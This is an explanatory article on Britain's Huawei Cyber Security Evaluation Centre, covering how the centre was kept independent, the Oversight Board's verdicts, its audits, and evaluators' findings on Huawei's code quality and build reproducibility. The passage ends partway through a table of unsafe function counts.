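# Huawei's UK Cyber Security Evaluation Centre and the state security evaluation of foreign technology suppliers

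## Why do governments examine foreign technology suppliers?

In a state security evaluation of a technology supplier, a government's own technical experts, or people working under their supervision, examine a company's products to advise ministers, public bodies and businesses on whether they can safely use them. Much of this work stays secret, but in a few cases governments have published a verdict on a foreign company's ordinary commercial products. Britain did so with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In 2010 British engineers began to inspect its products at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The United States, Germany and other countries acted against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Since 2025, American and British government institutes have tested Chinese AI models.

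Governments worry about foreign technology suppliers because the maker of an electronic device keeps some power over it after the sale. In *The Huawei and Snowden Questions*, Lysne (2018) attributes this power to three properties. The buyer cannot see most of what the device is able to do. The maker can change how it works years later through software updates. Most equipment also has an internet connection, through which the maker can collect information or even operate it remotely. Fifty years ago, a buyer who distrusted a machine could take it apart and understand it, but this is not realistic for a modern router. Lysne's best-documented example of misuse comes from papers that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave to the press. They describe how the agency altered Cisco routers and servers to send internet traffic back to it.

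### Source code, binaries and back doors

Programmers write software as source code, which a trained person can read. The Intelligence and Security Committee, the group of British parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies, called it "almost English" in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). A processor cannot run source code, so a program called a compiler first translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that the device executes. People can read a binary only with great effort. Suppliers usually ship the binary and keep the source code to themselves.

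A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. For example, a router's login program might set aside memory for a twenty-character password but fail to check the length of what people type. An attacker could then enter two hundred carefully chosen characters, overwrite the neighbouring memory and make the router run the attacker's own instructions. A back door is a hidden means of access that somebody put in the product deliberately, such as an extra password that only the program's author knows. Either could let in the same intruder, but a careful saboteur would prefer to leave out the length check, because an inspector who found the gap could not tell whether it was deliberate.

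Reading the source code is not enough either, because the router runs the binary compiled from it. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed why this matters in a 1983 lecture, later published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A saboteur can alter a compiler so that it adds a back door whenever it compiles the login program. A second change makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into every new copy of itself. The saboteur can then delete the added code from the compiler's source, and anyone who reads the source code of either program will find nothing wrong. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) goes through the steps.

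Evaluators therefore want binary equivalence, which is proof that the software running in a network came from the source code they inspected. In principle, they can get it by compiling that source themselves and comparing the result with the supplier's binary. As Thompson showed, they must still trust the compiler even if the two match exactly, but a match rules out the much cruder trick of showing inspectors one program and installing another.

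### Quality, sabotage and jurisdiction

A state evaluator may have to determine whether a foreign product is badly made, whether somebody has sabotaged it, or whether the supplier's home government could compel the company to misuse it. These questions are easy to confuse, but they need quite different evidence.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is the state's technical authority on cyber security. Its written criteria for recognising a "high risk vendor" treat engineering and home-state influence separately (NCSC, 2020). One criterion is the quality and openness of the vendor's engineering. Another covers the vendor's home state: how much influence it has over the company, whether it could attack British interests electronically, and whether its security laws could direct the company in ways that conflict with UK law. A company could therefore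 do well on one and badly on the other.

Testing is a good way to judge a product's quality. Evaluators can read the code, attack the product in a laboratory and study how the company builds and corrects its software. Anyone with the same access can reproduce the flaws they find, whatever their view of China or Russia. Evaluators can reach a fair verdict without finding every flaw, since a sample full of elementary errors is decent evidence about the code they did not read. But they cannot certify that no flaws remain. GCHQ told the Intelligence and Security Committee in 2008 that telecoms equipment held over a million lines of code, and that it was "just impossible" to go through so much and be sure of having found everything. Every supplier's products have some flaws, so to know whether a count is high, evaluators need to compare it with the count for another supplier's product tested in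 the same way.

An evaluation can provide stronger evidence of sabotage, such as a secret password in a login program, than of its absence. Part of the difficulty is the amount to inspect. The Washington Times (2012) summarised the view of the US House of Representatives' intelligence committee that nobody could really secure products with thousands of components and millions of lines of code against a manufacturer determined to compromise them. More inspectors and better tools can reduce this problem, but they help less when the next update compromises a clean product or when a deliberate flaw looks like an honest mistake.

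Evaluation also has a mathematical limit, which Lysne traces to Alan Turing's work on what computers can decide. No general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever behave maliciously. This rules out a universal test, but it is still possible to clear a particular small program or to design products that are easier to check. Lysne remarks that a random group of computing experts would split about evenly on whether buyers can verify equipment from an untrusted vendor.

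Testing equipment reveals almost nothing about the risk from a supplier's legal jurisdiction. The UK Government's *DRAFT Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003*, which ministers prepared for a proposed consultation on Huawei, gives the plainest explanation of this risk. It states that Chinese laws, including the National Intelligence Law of 2017, permit the state to require companies and their employees to do things harmful to the United Kingdom, and that an employee could receive such an order without Huawei's knowledge. If that is right, the risk remains even if Huawei's management is honest and its code is sound on the day of the inspection. Examining a router in 2010, for example, could not have revealed an order that Beijing might give under a 2017 law. Governments therefore have to rely on readings of foreign law, intelligence about how the foreign state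 uses its powers, and that state's record of cyber attacks. Some of this evidence is secret, much of it is arguable, and an outsider cannot check it by repeating a laboratory test.

The NCSC's verdict on ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, was largely of this kind. It concluded that nobody could mitigate the national security risks of using ZTE equipment in Britain's existing telecoms infrastructure. In a letter reported by Computer Weekly, the NCSC cited the Chinese state's "powers of compulsion" and argued that protection against interference with one vendor's equipment depends largely on also having equipment from other vendors.

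Without testing the supplier, engineers can use its product's place in the network to work out what the supplier could see or switch off if its government compelled it. They can then design the network to limit that access and control. The NCSC took this approach in 2020 when it advised operators to keep high-risk vendors out of the most sensitive functions and never to rely on one of them alone.

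A government can find that a company's products are insecure without finding that the company spies. In October 2012 the press reported that a White House review had found no evidence of Huawei spying on the United States but had found "sloppy coding" that third parties could exploit. The Intelligence and Security Committee repeated these reports in its own account. Ian Levy, then technical director of the NCSC, told the BBC that Huawei's poor engineering concerned him more than any Chinese attempt to spy through it, according to Silicon UK's *NCSC Expert Calls Huawei Security ‘Very, Very Shoddy’*. The remedies also differ, because a supplier can fix bad code given time and money but cannot change the law of the country where it has its headquarters.

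### How Huawei came into Britain's networks

Huawei entered Britain's telecoms network through a commercial tender. The company, founded in 1987 by Ren Zhengfei, a former officer of the People's Liberation Army, was looking for large customers abroad. In 2003 BT, the former state telephone monopoly, which still ran much of the country's telecoms infrastructure, invited bids for its "21st Century Network", a plan costing up to £10 billion to carry all its traffic, including phone calls, over fibre-optic cable using internet technology.

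After two years of talks with more than 300 potential suppliers, BT (2005) named eight. Huawei won a share in two of the programme's five parts. Huawei and Fujitsu would supply the access equipment, which connects customers' lines to the new network, and Huawei and Ciena would supply the electronics that send signals down the fibre. Cisco and Lucent would supply the large routers at the core. BT and Huawei had signed their contract by December 2005 (Light Reading, *BT Signs 21CN Deals*, 2005), and installation began in January 2007.

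Officials had known of Huawei's interest in the BT contract since 2003, when BT told them. They considered blocking the contract but decided against it. The Cabinet Office first told the Intelligence and Security Committee that officials had believed they had no power to intervene. It later conceded that the Telecommunications Act 1984 gave them that power, and that they had feared damage to trade and diplomacy and a compensation claim from BT that could run to hundreds of millions of pounds. In March 2005 a government body for infrastructure security recommended that operators should not use "an untrusted supplier's equipment". BT signed the contract nine months later. Ministers first heard of the security concerns in January 2006, when officials sought the Home Secretary's agreement to help BT monitor Huawei's work. By then it would have been more expensive to refuse the equipment, and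 the government was left to manage the risk.

The danger that worried officials was mostly hypothetical. The Security Service, MI5, told the committee in 2008 that the Chinese state might in theory exploit vulnerabilities in the equipment to enter BT's network. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes assessments for ministers, had warned that such an attack could let China intercept or disrupt traffic and would be very hard to detect.

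GCHQ worked with BT on a network design that would limit what any intruder could do. As other operators bought from Huawei, an arrangement with BT alone no longer covered the risk, and in February 2010 the government raised its concerns with Huawei's British subsidiary and proposed an evaluation centre. HCSEC opened that November. Huawei owned and funded it, and GCHQ dealt with it on the government's behalf. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report* (2015) describes the centre as a crucial part of arrangements for mitigating "any perceived risks" to national security from Huawei's place in critical infrastructure. The phrase could cover bad code, sabotage and Chinese law, and it committed neither side to the view that any of these risks was real. In 2011 the Cabinet Office gave the committee a more specific aim, which was to reduce the risk of using Huawei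 equipment to roughly that of using equipment from established manufacturers, including large American ones.

GCHQ described the centre's job largely in terms of preventing sabotage. The centre would sample new hardware and software at random, but its main task was to check updates before operators installed them, because GCHQ's experts thought malicious code was most likely to be hidden there. It was never meant to check everything, and at first it could not check very deeply, because Huawei's head office was reluctant to let all of its code leave China. The centre downloaded the first of the "platform" code only in March 2012. Use of the centre was voluntary, and in 2013 only three of the five British operators with Huawei equipment used it.

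The committee complained that year that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and the government responded by creating the Oversight Board in 2014. In 2020, ministers banned the purchase of Huawei's 5G equipment from 2021 and ordered its removal from 5G networks by 2027. The House of Commons Defence Committee covers this decision in *The Security of 5G* (2020).

### Kaspersky and the AI institutes

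Kaspersky, which is based in Moscow, sells antivirus software. An antivirus product has to open every file on a computer, monitor other programs and stop or delete whatever it identifies as dangerous, so it runs with some of the highest privileges the operating system grants. It also takes frequent new instructions from the company's servers and may send suspicious files back for analysis. Any good antivirus product works this way, wherever its maker is based, but the same abilities could be used for spying. For that reason, the argument over Kaspersky has focused more on Russian law and the company's position in Russia than on the quality of its code. The United States barred its software from federal computers in 2017 and from sale in 2024.

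The government bodies that evaluate AI models are newer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the AI testing unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a testing body that the British government founded in 2023. Some of the Chinese systems the two bodies have assessed are open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and test them. Outsiders can therefore try to repeat the evaluations, which the public could never do with Huawei's source code.

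## How was the Huawei centre kept independent of the company that owned it?

In 2013 the Intelligence and Security Committee discovered that all 22 people working at HCSEC were Huawei employees. Its members had assumed that Huawei paid for the centre and that GCHQ ran it. The committee thought that having Huawei's own staff judge the security of its products was unlikely to provide enough assurance, or to appear to, and it strongly recommended that GCHQ employ the centre's staff instead.

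GCHQ had defended the arrangement in its evidence. The centre's director was a former GCHQ deputy director, and according to GCHQ he was the only non-Chinese employee at Huawei with full power over budgets and hiring. No Chinese national had a say in his technical staff's pay, bonuses or promotion. GCHQ also saw advantages in having Huawei employees do the work. They could use the company's internal database of defects, which Huawei almost never opened to outsiders, and press its developers in China to write better code. In GCHQ's experience, independent testing firms had too little influence over the company to do this.

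The committee found this unconvincing, because better engineering would not protect Britain against flaws inserted deliberately. GCHQ had also compared Huawei's employees with outside contractors, whereas the committee was proposing GCHQ's own staff, from whom Huawei had no commercial reason to withhold data. If that proved impossible, the committee wanted GCHQ at least to audit the centre's work formally and the government to help choose its staff.

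The UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee’s Report of Session 2013-14* (2013) left the question of who should employ the centre's staff to a review by Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser. He concluded in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), published that December, that the staff should stay with Huawei, mainly because they would otherwise lose full access to its equipment, code and design teams. Huawei had also signed non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of its own suppliers, which would complicate the work of anyone outside the company. Taxpayers might also face liabilities if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its British customers.

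These arguments about access are reasonable, but they do not answer the committee's point about deliberate flaws, because an inspector who finds something that looks like sabotage is still a Huawei employee, however freely he can talk to the company's developers. Darroch thought the centre was already independent enough, and he called Huawei's cooperation exemplary after some early problems. GCHQ had been slightly less positive in January, when it told the committee that senior Huawei staff sometimes objected to the cost of the requirements.

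Darroch recommended closer supervision after talking to the committee's chairman. GCHQ could already veto recruits through security vetting, and it would now lead the selection of senior managers. A new Oversight Board would check the centre's performance and independence, with a yearly external audit. Formal deadlines would replace the informal understandings about when Huawei handed over code and equipment. These measures were close to the minimum the committee had said it would accept.

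### The Oversight Board

The Board began work in early 2014 and usually met quarterly. Its first chair was Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's head of cyber security, who went on to run the NCSC. Lindy Cameron succeeded him in both posts in October 2020. The deputy chair was Ryan Ding, an executive director of Huawei's main board. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* lists eleven members. Five were government officials, four worked for Huawei (three executives and HCSEC's own managing director), and two were executives from Huawei's customers BT and Vodafone.

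The officials were one short of a majority, but this mattered little because, under its terms of reference, the Board worked by consensus, and GCHQ, as chair, could make the final decision if members disagreed. The Board had no power over what the operators bought, and it stayed out of the centre's daily work. It reported to the National Security Adviser, who passed the report to ministers on the National Security Council and sent a summary to the Intelligence and Security Committee.

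Members unanimously agreed the first report and the reports on 2018, 2019 and 2020. Ding and his colleagues therefore agreed to a document that described "serious and systematic defects" in their own company's engineering, which made it hard for Huawei to dismiss the findings as the work of a hostile government.

Reaching unanimity may have meant leaving some material out of the HCSEC Oversight Board's reports. In the *Annual Report 2019*, members promised to keep considering any objection from Huawei that a matter was commercially sensitive or had no bearing on British cyber security, provided they could still report the risks. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Board ever left out anything important because of such objections. The Board stated that it had no secret annex and that the published text was its full analysis. However, its first annual report left out two attachments to the terms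 of reference as commercially sensitive: the agreement on how quickly Huawei had to supply information, and the letter in which Huawei's headquarters granted HCSEC its operational independence.

GCHQ, and later the NCSC within it, was involved in almost everything else. It sponsored the staff's clearances, led the senior appointments, approved the test programme and reviewed the centre's technical competence, and one of its officials chaired the Board that received the review. The NCSC repeatedly described HCSEC's expertise as world-class, and it may well have been right, but it had largely shaped the centre it was praising. These arrangements separated HCSEC from Huawei much more than from the British state.

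### Money and staff

Huawei still owned and funded HCSEC after US sanctions led the company to move the centre into a new subsidiary in November 2020. HCSEC's managing director controlled spending within an annual budget agreed with Huawei. There is no sign that the company underfunded the centre. In January 2015 Huawei told visiting British officials that it would pay for a larger building, and HCSEC finished moving in by November 2018. The centre's 2018 budget was 160% of its 2017 budget, partly because of the move. The move ran late, which the Board attributed to the building's layout and to logistics, not to Huawei's headquarters.

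All permanent staff had to be British nationals with Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services must hold. Clearance typically took six months. Until they received it, new recruits worked under escort, had their work checked by cleared colleagues, and could not contribute directly to evaluation reports.

In 2014 two recruits left because they were not cooperating properly with vetting, and HCSEC dismissed one of them. In 2018 another recruit failed vetting after starting work and had to leave. The vetting requirement also made hiring harder, because some recruits resigned when they saw the questionnaire. Another difficulty was that few people had the right skills and wanted to work in Banbury. HCSEC had 25 staff in 2014, 38 at the end of 2018 and 39 at the end of both 2019 and 2020, against a budget for about 40.

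Vetting checks whether the state can trust a person with secrets, but it doesn't limit the influence an employer has through pay. The first audit found that senior managers at Huawei's British subsidiary had been calculating the bonuses of HCSEC's staff, and that HCSEC's own managers learned the amounts only after Huawei had issued them. This is hard to reconcile with GCHQ's assurance to the committee in 2013 that the technical staff were "managed entirely within the Cell", its name for the centre. The modest remedy was that HCSEC's managers would in future review the final bonuses to confirm that they matched expectations.

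Huawei also kept a say in who ran the centre. GCHQ chaired the selection panel for senior posts, but the panel's decision had to be unanimous, so either side could block a candidate. GCHQ and Huawei first used this process to replace the retiring managing director. Martin and Ian Levy, GCHQ's technical director, interviewed three people with Huawei's global head of cyber security, and the panel chose David Pollington, who had spent twelve years at Microsoft. Pollington then travelled to Shenzhen, where Huawei ratified the appointment. He started in March 2015. The government complained that the process had been too slow and complicated, though it was happy with the result.

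### Choosing the products and reporting the flaws

The NCSC had "sole and absolute discretion" to decide which Huawei products mattered to national security and so fell within the Board's remit. But day to day, it set priorities together with the operators and HCSEC, partly to stop any one operator from dominating the programme for commercial reasons. An NCSC technical director approved the final list.

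The NCSC wanted HCSEC to examine every relevant product at least once every two years, and the centre was meeting this target in 2019. That year it completed 42 security evaluations of single products in isolation, four larger studies of Huawei equipment as operators had installed it, and eight reports on whether Huawei had fixed earlier problems. With 39 people, that is less than nine months of one person's time per report, even if everybody did nothing else. HCSEC could cover so much only because it had built software tools that scanned all the code, so analysts could concentrate on the riskiest parts.

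HCSEC's rule since 2012 had been to tell the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters about a flaw at the same time, once its analysts had confirmed it and judged how serious it was. If Huawei heard first, it could prepare an explanation before anybody asked for one, and the Chinese state might learn of the flaw while British networks were still exposed. Telling Huawei much later would delay its engineers' work on the repair.

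As an exception to the rule, when a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, HCSEC could delay giving Huawei the full details until the British side had assessed the danger and protected itself. The exception came into use in 2019. This is probably the best evidence that HCSEC was independent in practice, since people paid by Huawei were withholding information from it about a dangerous flaw in its equipment.

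The same year, auditors also found breaches in which three reports had gone to Huawei before HCSEC formally disclosed them to the NCSC or the operators. HCSEC had rated the issues in all three as low-impact. It changed its system so that nobody could produce a report for Huawei without also producing one for the British side.

Nobody has published a case in which HCSEC's staff found a flaw that looked deliberate. Darroch wrote in 2013 that honest mistakes could explain every vulnerability found up to then, and the NCSC later said it did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference. So there is no direct evidence of how Huawei employees would behave if they found sabotage by Huawei, which was the committee's original worry.

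### The yearly audit

From 2014 the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited HCSEC's independence every year. The British government paid for the audits, but Huawei had some influence over them because the Board's chair and deputy chair both had to agree on the auditor. The auditors usually settled the scope, carried out a trial run or preliminary review, and then did the full audit. In the first year the trial run was partly a chance for HCSEC to fix problems before the final report.

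The auditors looked at six areas: budgeting, personnel, purchasing, the planning of evaluations, cooperation from the rest of Huawei, and the reporting of results. In each, they assessed whether HCSEC had suitable rules and used its records to check whether people followed them. To test the rule on disclosure, for example, they could compare the dates on which Huawei and the NCSC received a report.

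The Board also agreed what the auditors would leave out. They gave no opinion on whether the overall governance model, in which Huawei owned the laboratory that inspected its products, was appropriate, although the committee had objected to that model in 2013. They did not judge the skill of the staff or the quality of the technical work, which the NCSC reviewed separately. They also did not check physical access to the building or electronic access to its computers, including whether somebody at Huawei could get into HCSEC's systems. Government security teams did assess the new building and found it secure enough. A clean audit therefore meant only that HCSEC was following its own rules on matters such as money, hiring and reporting.

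Within those limits, the results were good. The first audit found three weaknesses, all of which the Board rated low-risk: the bonuses, missing records of who had approved the budget, and four staff who were working before their clearance came through. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2016 that the second audit had produced four low-priority findings and two advisory notes, one of them about the centre's cleaners. For 2017, the Board described problems with record keeping. The table lists the later audits and the number of products that HCSEC evaluated.

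| Year | Product evaluations | Auditors' findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | Two low-rated findings and two advisory points, on record keeping |
| 2018 | 39 | One low-rated finding, on late deliveries from Huawei; two advisory points, on progress reviews and records |
| 2019 | 42 | Late deliveries; three reports that reached Huawei first; one employee wrongly listed as past probation |
| 2020 | 24 | Late deliveries; no valid letter of authority after 20 December; three staff without clearance; missing monthly progress reviews |

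The pandemic caused most of the fall in 2020, because HCSEC's staff could do their core work only inside the secure building. It also explains the delayed clearances and some of the missing reviews.

### What HCSEC needed from Huawei

Vetting and the disclosure rule both worked when something went wrong. HCSEC's independence was weaker wherever it relied on Huawei to keep providing something. The clearest example is in the 2020 audit, which the HCSEC Oversight Board summarised in its *Annual Report 2021*. HCSEC's managing director could control its finances, hiring and purchasing only because Huawei delegated those powers in a letter of authority. The letter expired on 20 December 2020, and the auditors found that Huawei had not issued another. Huawei had done so by the time the Board reported in June 2021, and the Board concluded that the lapse had not affected HCSEC's independence. That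 may be true of those months, but ten years after the centre opened, its independence still depended on a document that Huawei had to renew.

HCSEC also relied on Huawei to supply the products it inspected, with deadlines of 12 weeks for hardware and 30 days for source code. In 2019 Huawei missed the deadline for five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests. One of the late software deliveries held up a scheduled evaluation until the managing director intervened. In 2020 Huawei was late on six of nine hardware requests, though nine is a small number and shipping was difficult that year. The Board was satisfied that the delays did no harm. But auditors had raised the same problem since the 2017 audit, the Board listed it as unresolved in 2021, and there is no sign that Huawei faced any consequences for it.

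The Board's most serious complaint in its 2021 report was that a "contractual matter" had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products HCSEC analysed. The auditors' four findings did not mention this, although the planning of evaluations was within their scope. The Board blamed uncertainty about the Telecommunications (Security) Bill, which was then before Parliament and would give ministers new powers over suppliers such as Huawei. It did not identify the contract or the other party, or say whether any product went unexamined as a result. It insisted that no contract or negotiation should unduly constrain the NCSC, and added only that Huawei "understands the Oversight Board's position". The Board made the point in several places in a short report, so it evidently thought it important, but it still concluded that HCSEC was providing "effective, independent oversight".

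Until then Huawei had a good commercial reason to cooperate. The committee noted in 2013 that a record of openness in Britain could help the company prove itself to other governments. That reason was weaker after the 5G ban of July 2020. The timing suggests a connection with the dispute over the NCSC's discretion, but the Board did not draw one.

The 2021 report also, unusually, records the separate views of groups within the Board. The officials and the operators stressed that HCSEC had to keep functioning properly while the bill went through Parliament. The NCSC regarded the centre as essential to managing the risks of Huawei equipment in British networks, and some of that equipment would remain in place for years. Huawei confirmed that HCSEC would keep its existing model for 2021.

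## What did the evaluators find in Huawei's equipment, and how?

HCSEC's engineers found that Huawei wrote much of its software badly and kept track of it even less well. In 2018 they reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other faults to British operators, many of them both serious and basic. The HCSEC Oversight Board considered the number broadly in line with earlier years, given how many products the engineers had tested. The Board's official verdicts were favourable until 2018, although the evaluators had known about some of the worst problems for years.

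### The seven verdicts

The HCSEC Oversight Board published one report a year from 2015 to 2021, each mostly about the previous calendar year. The first three concluded that HCSEC had met its obligation to provide assurance that any risks to national security from Huawei's place in critical networks had been "sufficiently mitigated". The UK Government repeated the phrase when it published the third report in July 2017. A year later, in its *Annual Report 2018*, the Board wrote that it could provide "only limited assurance" that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated.

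| Report | Year covered | Verdict on the risks | Verdict on Huawei's engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | 2014 | Sufficiently mitigated | Starting to benefit from HCSEC's advice |
| May 2016 | 2015 | Sufficiently mitigated | Improving, but below industry good practice |
| July 2017 | 2016 | Sufficiently mitigated | Source code incomplete, builds not repeatable |
| July 2018 | 2017 | Limited assurance | Repeated discovery of "critical shortfalls" |
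| March 2019 | 2018 | Limited assurance | No material progress, further faults |
| September 2020 | 2019 | Limited assurance | Limited progress |
| June 2021 | 2020 | No level stated | Known faults being fixed, no overall improvement |

The HCSEC Oversight Board's "limited assurance" was essentially a judgement about future risk. Huawei developed and supported its products in a way that made the risks hard to manage over the long term, and the Board had seen nothing to suggest that the company could change this. The Board explained in 2019 that the phrase was not a comment on the current security of British networks, which were no more vulnerable than a year earlier. The Board could give even limited assurance only because HCSEC knew the existing equipment well enough for the NCSC to tell Huawei what to repair in an emergency, but new products would be harder to vouch for.

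In 2021 the HCSEC Oversight Board did not repeat the phrase or give any other level of assurance. It praised Huawei for fixing individual faults, and the NCSC expected the new telecoms security law to let it offer better assurance. But the Board also did not discuss in detail several areas where Huawei had done badly, such as managing its software components. The milder tone is therefore weak evidence that the products had improved.

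### What the early verdicts left out

The first report contained little about the equipment. The Register (2015) observed that it did not go into the technology or the threats, and that its main message was that the centre was properly run.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* was more candid, saying that Huawei's code had improved over five years but was still below industry good practice. Huawei's programmers still used text-copying functions that don't limit how much they copy. HCSEC had found some of the flaws with widely available scanning tools, and three of its discoveries in 2015 had required intervention in operators' working systems. The overall verdict was still the same as the year before.

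Also in 2016, at the NCSC's request, HCSEC wrote a report on how Huawei kept track of its source code and the tools that turned it into finished software. The report described many of the faults that the HCSEC Oversight Board would publish in 2019, but Huawei rejected the findings. Yet in July 2017, reporting on 2016, the Board declared for a third time that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated. By 2019, the Board considered it clear that the faults remained and affected product lines across the company.

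The HCSEC Oversight Board said in 2018 that the previous year's report had already described two even more basic problems: Huawei's headquarters was extracting only part of the source code to send to HCSEC, and Huawei could not reliably produce the same software twice from the same code.

The Board reached its early verdicts partly because it was answering a narrow question, whether HCSEC had "fulfilled its obligations". In 2016 GCHQ advised only that the centre's work was appropriate for "the current stage" of the arrangements. The Board may also have trusted Huawei to put things right, since the company promised in December 2016 to supply its full code. But "sufficiently mitigated" describes risks to the country, and that judgement is hard to defend for a year in which the evaluators were reading incomplete code that they could not match to the software in the networks. The early verdicts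 are decent evidence that HCSEC was working as agreed, but they are a weak basis for concluding that Huawei's equipment was sound.

For the same reason, the 2018 downgrade does not mean Huawei's software had suddenly become worse. The Board gave two technical reasons for it: the problem with builds, and the NCSC's discovery in September 2017 that Huawei was not properly controlling some critical software it bought from another company. Neither explains why the old verdict had lasted so long. Huawei's own executives on the Board agreed to this report too.

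### How HCSEC tested the equipment

In 2016, the HCSEC Oversight Board described two kinds of test that HCSEC used. In one, the product evaluation, engineers examined a piece of equipment by itself, usually without knowing how an operator would use it. They checked how well it handled faulty or hostile messages and whether it met the security settings Huawei had declared for it. They also ran automated searches of the code, partly with tools they had written for Huawei's products.

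A solution evaluation was slower and more like a real attack. HCSEC built a replica of part of an operator's network, with the operator's own settings if possible, and used earlier findings to list likely weak points. The engineers then attacked those points and revised the list as they learned more. This took so much work that HCSEC aimed to do only four a year.

To decide where to look first, HCSEC and GCHQ ranked types of equipment by how much damage a flaw could do and how easily an attacker could reach it. They rated mobile base stations a large risk. Market share was the only fact about Huawei they used in the ranking, so GCHQ could have applied the same method to any supplier.

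The tests found much the same kinds of flaw each year. Some products had factory-set passwords, and others used weak encryption. Many had overflows like those described earlier, in which an overlong message overwrites neighbouring memory, and some of these were in parts of the equipment that accepted messages from the public. The HCSEC Oversight Board said that an attacker who knew of such flaws and could reach them might be able to read customers' traffic, change how equipment behaved or stop part of a network from working. Most British operators had designed their networks so that outsiders could not easily reach the more sensitive equipment.

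### Binary equivalence

Binary equivalence was meant to show that the software in British networks was built from the source code HCSEC had inspected. The two could differ even if Huawei was not deceiving anyone. A router might run an older version, or one that included files HCSEC had never received. Huawei's engineers might also correct a flaw in the source code without the correction reaching the network.

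To rule this out, HCSEC had to establish binary equivalence in four steps:

1. Huawei supplies the complete source code, along with the compilers, scripts and settings that its own engineers use to build the product.
2. HCSEC builds the product itself in Banbury.
3. HCSEC compares its binary with the version that Huawei has officially released. The two need not be identical, because a compiler may, for example, insert the date, but HCSEC must be able to explain any differences.
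4. HCSEC checks that the operator has installed the same release.

HCSEC first tried this in 2011 but could not complete the first step. The HCSEC Oversight Board later explained that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for the features that British operators had bought. HCSEC could not rebuild a product from only part of its code, though the team may have left out the rest innocently, to save effort. Huawei finished sending the full code in 2017, ahead of the deadline, and HCSEC observed that every new package contained more code than the old one.

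The second step also failed when Huawei's engineers could not repeat their own builds. A study of four products from different parts of the company found the same problem in each. HCSEC investigated why, and the HCSEC Oversight Board published the results in 2019. Some of Huawei's compilers were non-deterministic, meaning they could produce different binaries from the same source code. Others changed their output according to settings on the computer running them. Huawei's build computers were often cluttered with source code and leftovers from earlier jobs, and HCSEC could not easily recreate many of these machines.

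The source code was in a similar state. A product might contain several copies of one component, or two components with the same version number but significantly different contents. A new release sometimes contained an older version of a component than the previous release did. Some components depended on each other in a circle. The British authorities had been asking Huawei to fix these problems since 2010. Huawei had spent money on improvements, but they had not reached every team.

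These faults would matter even without concerns about China. If a company does not know exactly what is in each version of its software, it cannot be sure that a flaw fixed in one version is gone from the others. HCSEC also had to repeat much of its work. In 2019 it analysed five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four British operators. Huawei said all five belonged to a single worldwide product line, but the NCSC had no evidence of this, so it could not rely on anyone else's tests.

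By July 2018 Huawei and HCSEC had managed to build one of the four pilot products, a piece of broadband equipment, repeatably. No British operator could install that version because it did not work with other software in their networks. The Board had hoped for the remaining three in the first half of 2018, but HCSEC had not finished checking them by the end of the year. HCSEC and the NCSC then agreed that it would be better to redesign Huawei's build process from scratch than to continue product by product.

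Progress in 2019 was better than this suggested. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2020 that HCSEC had verified binary equivalence for eight product builds, and that Huawei had greatly simplified the process for some products. Huawei also promised equivalence for all official releases of network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC was still not satisfied, because a well-run company produces repeatable builds as a by-product of ordinary work, while Huawei was producing them as a special project for Britain. The NCSC doubted that it would keep this up. In 2021 the Board again reported eight builds, but did not make clear whether these were additional.

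HCSEC spent about eight years reading source code before it could connect any of it to a released product. This weakens its reassuring results more than its criticisms of Huawei. A flaw that engineers find by attacking the finished equipment is real whatever the source code looks like. But when HCSEC found source code clean, it usually couldn't show that the code in the network was the same.

### Two versions of a 4G base station

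Huawei had been promising for years to improve its software, and in June 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board asked HCSEC to test this by comparing two major versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network by radio. Huawei had meant the later version to benefit from its improvement programme. The NCSC hoped for broad and consistent progress, though it did not expect perfection. The Board published unusually detailed results in 2019.

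Some of the results concerned OpenSSL, a free software library that thousands of products use to encrypt their connections. Because it often processes data from strangers, its volunteers and users watch it closely and publish flaws along with corrected versions. A manufacturer should normally keep one up-to-date copy in a product. In the older version of the base station's software, HCSEC found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL from four different releases, 304 partial copies, scattered fragments, and files that Huawei's programmers had altered.

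In the later version, Huawei had reduced the complete copies of OpenSSL to six and the partial copies to 17. The product's security had improved much less than these counts, because fragments and altered files remained and the software still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006. Published flaws are especially dangerous because attackers can look up how they work. The official fix might not fit a file that Huawei had altered, and replacing the six complete copies would have left the fragments in place.

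HCSEC also examined how the later software copied data in memory. C's standard `memcpy` function copies as many characters as the programmer specifies, even if the destination is too small. Safer versions also take the size of the destination and don't copy more than will fit. Huawei's own rules, compulsory since 2013, required programmers to use the safer versions. HCSEC counted the direct calls to each kind in the compiled software of a circuit board that handled messages from outside the network, where careful programming matters most.

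| Type of function | What it does | Safe calls | Unsafe calls | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `memcpy` | Copies a block of memory | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | About 11% |
| `strcpy` | Copies a piece of text | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | About 22% |
| `sprintf` | Assembles text from several parts | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | About 9% |

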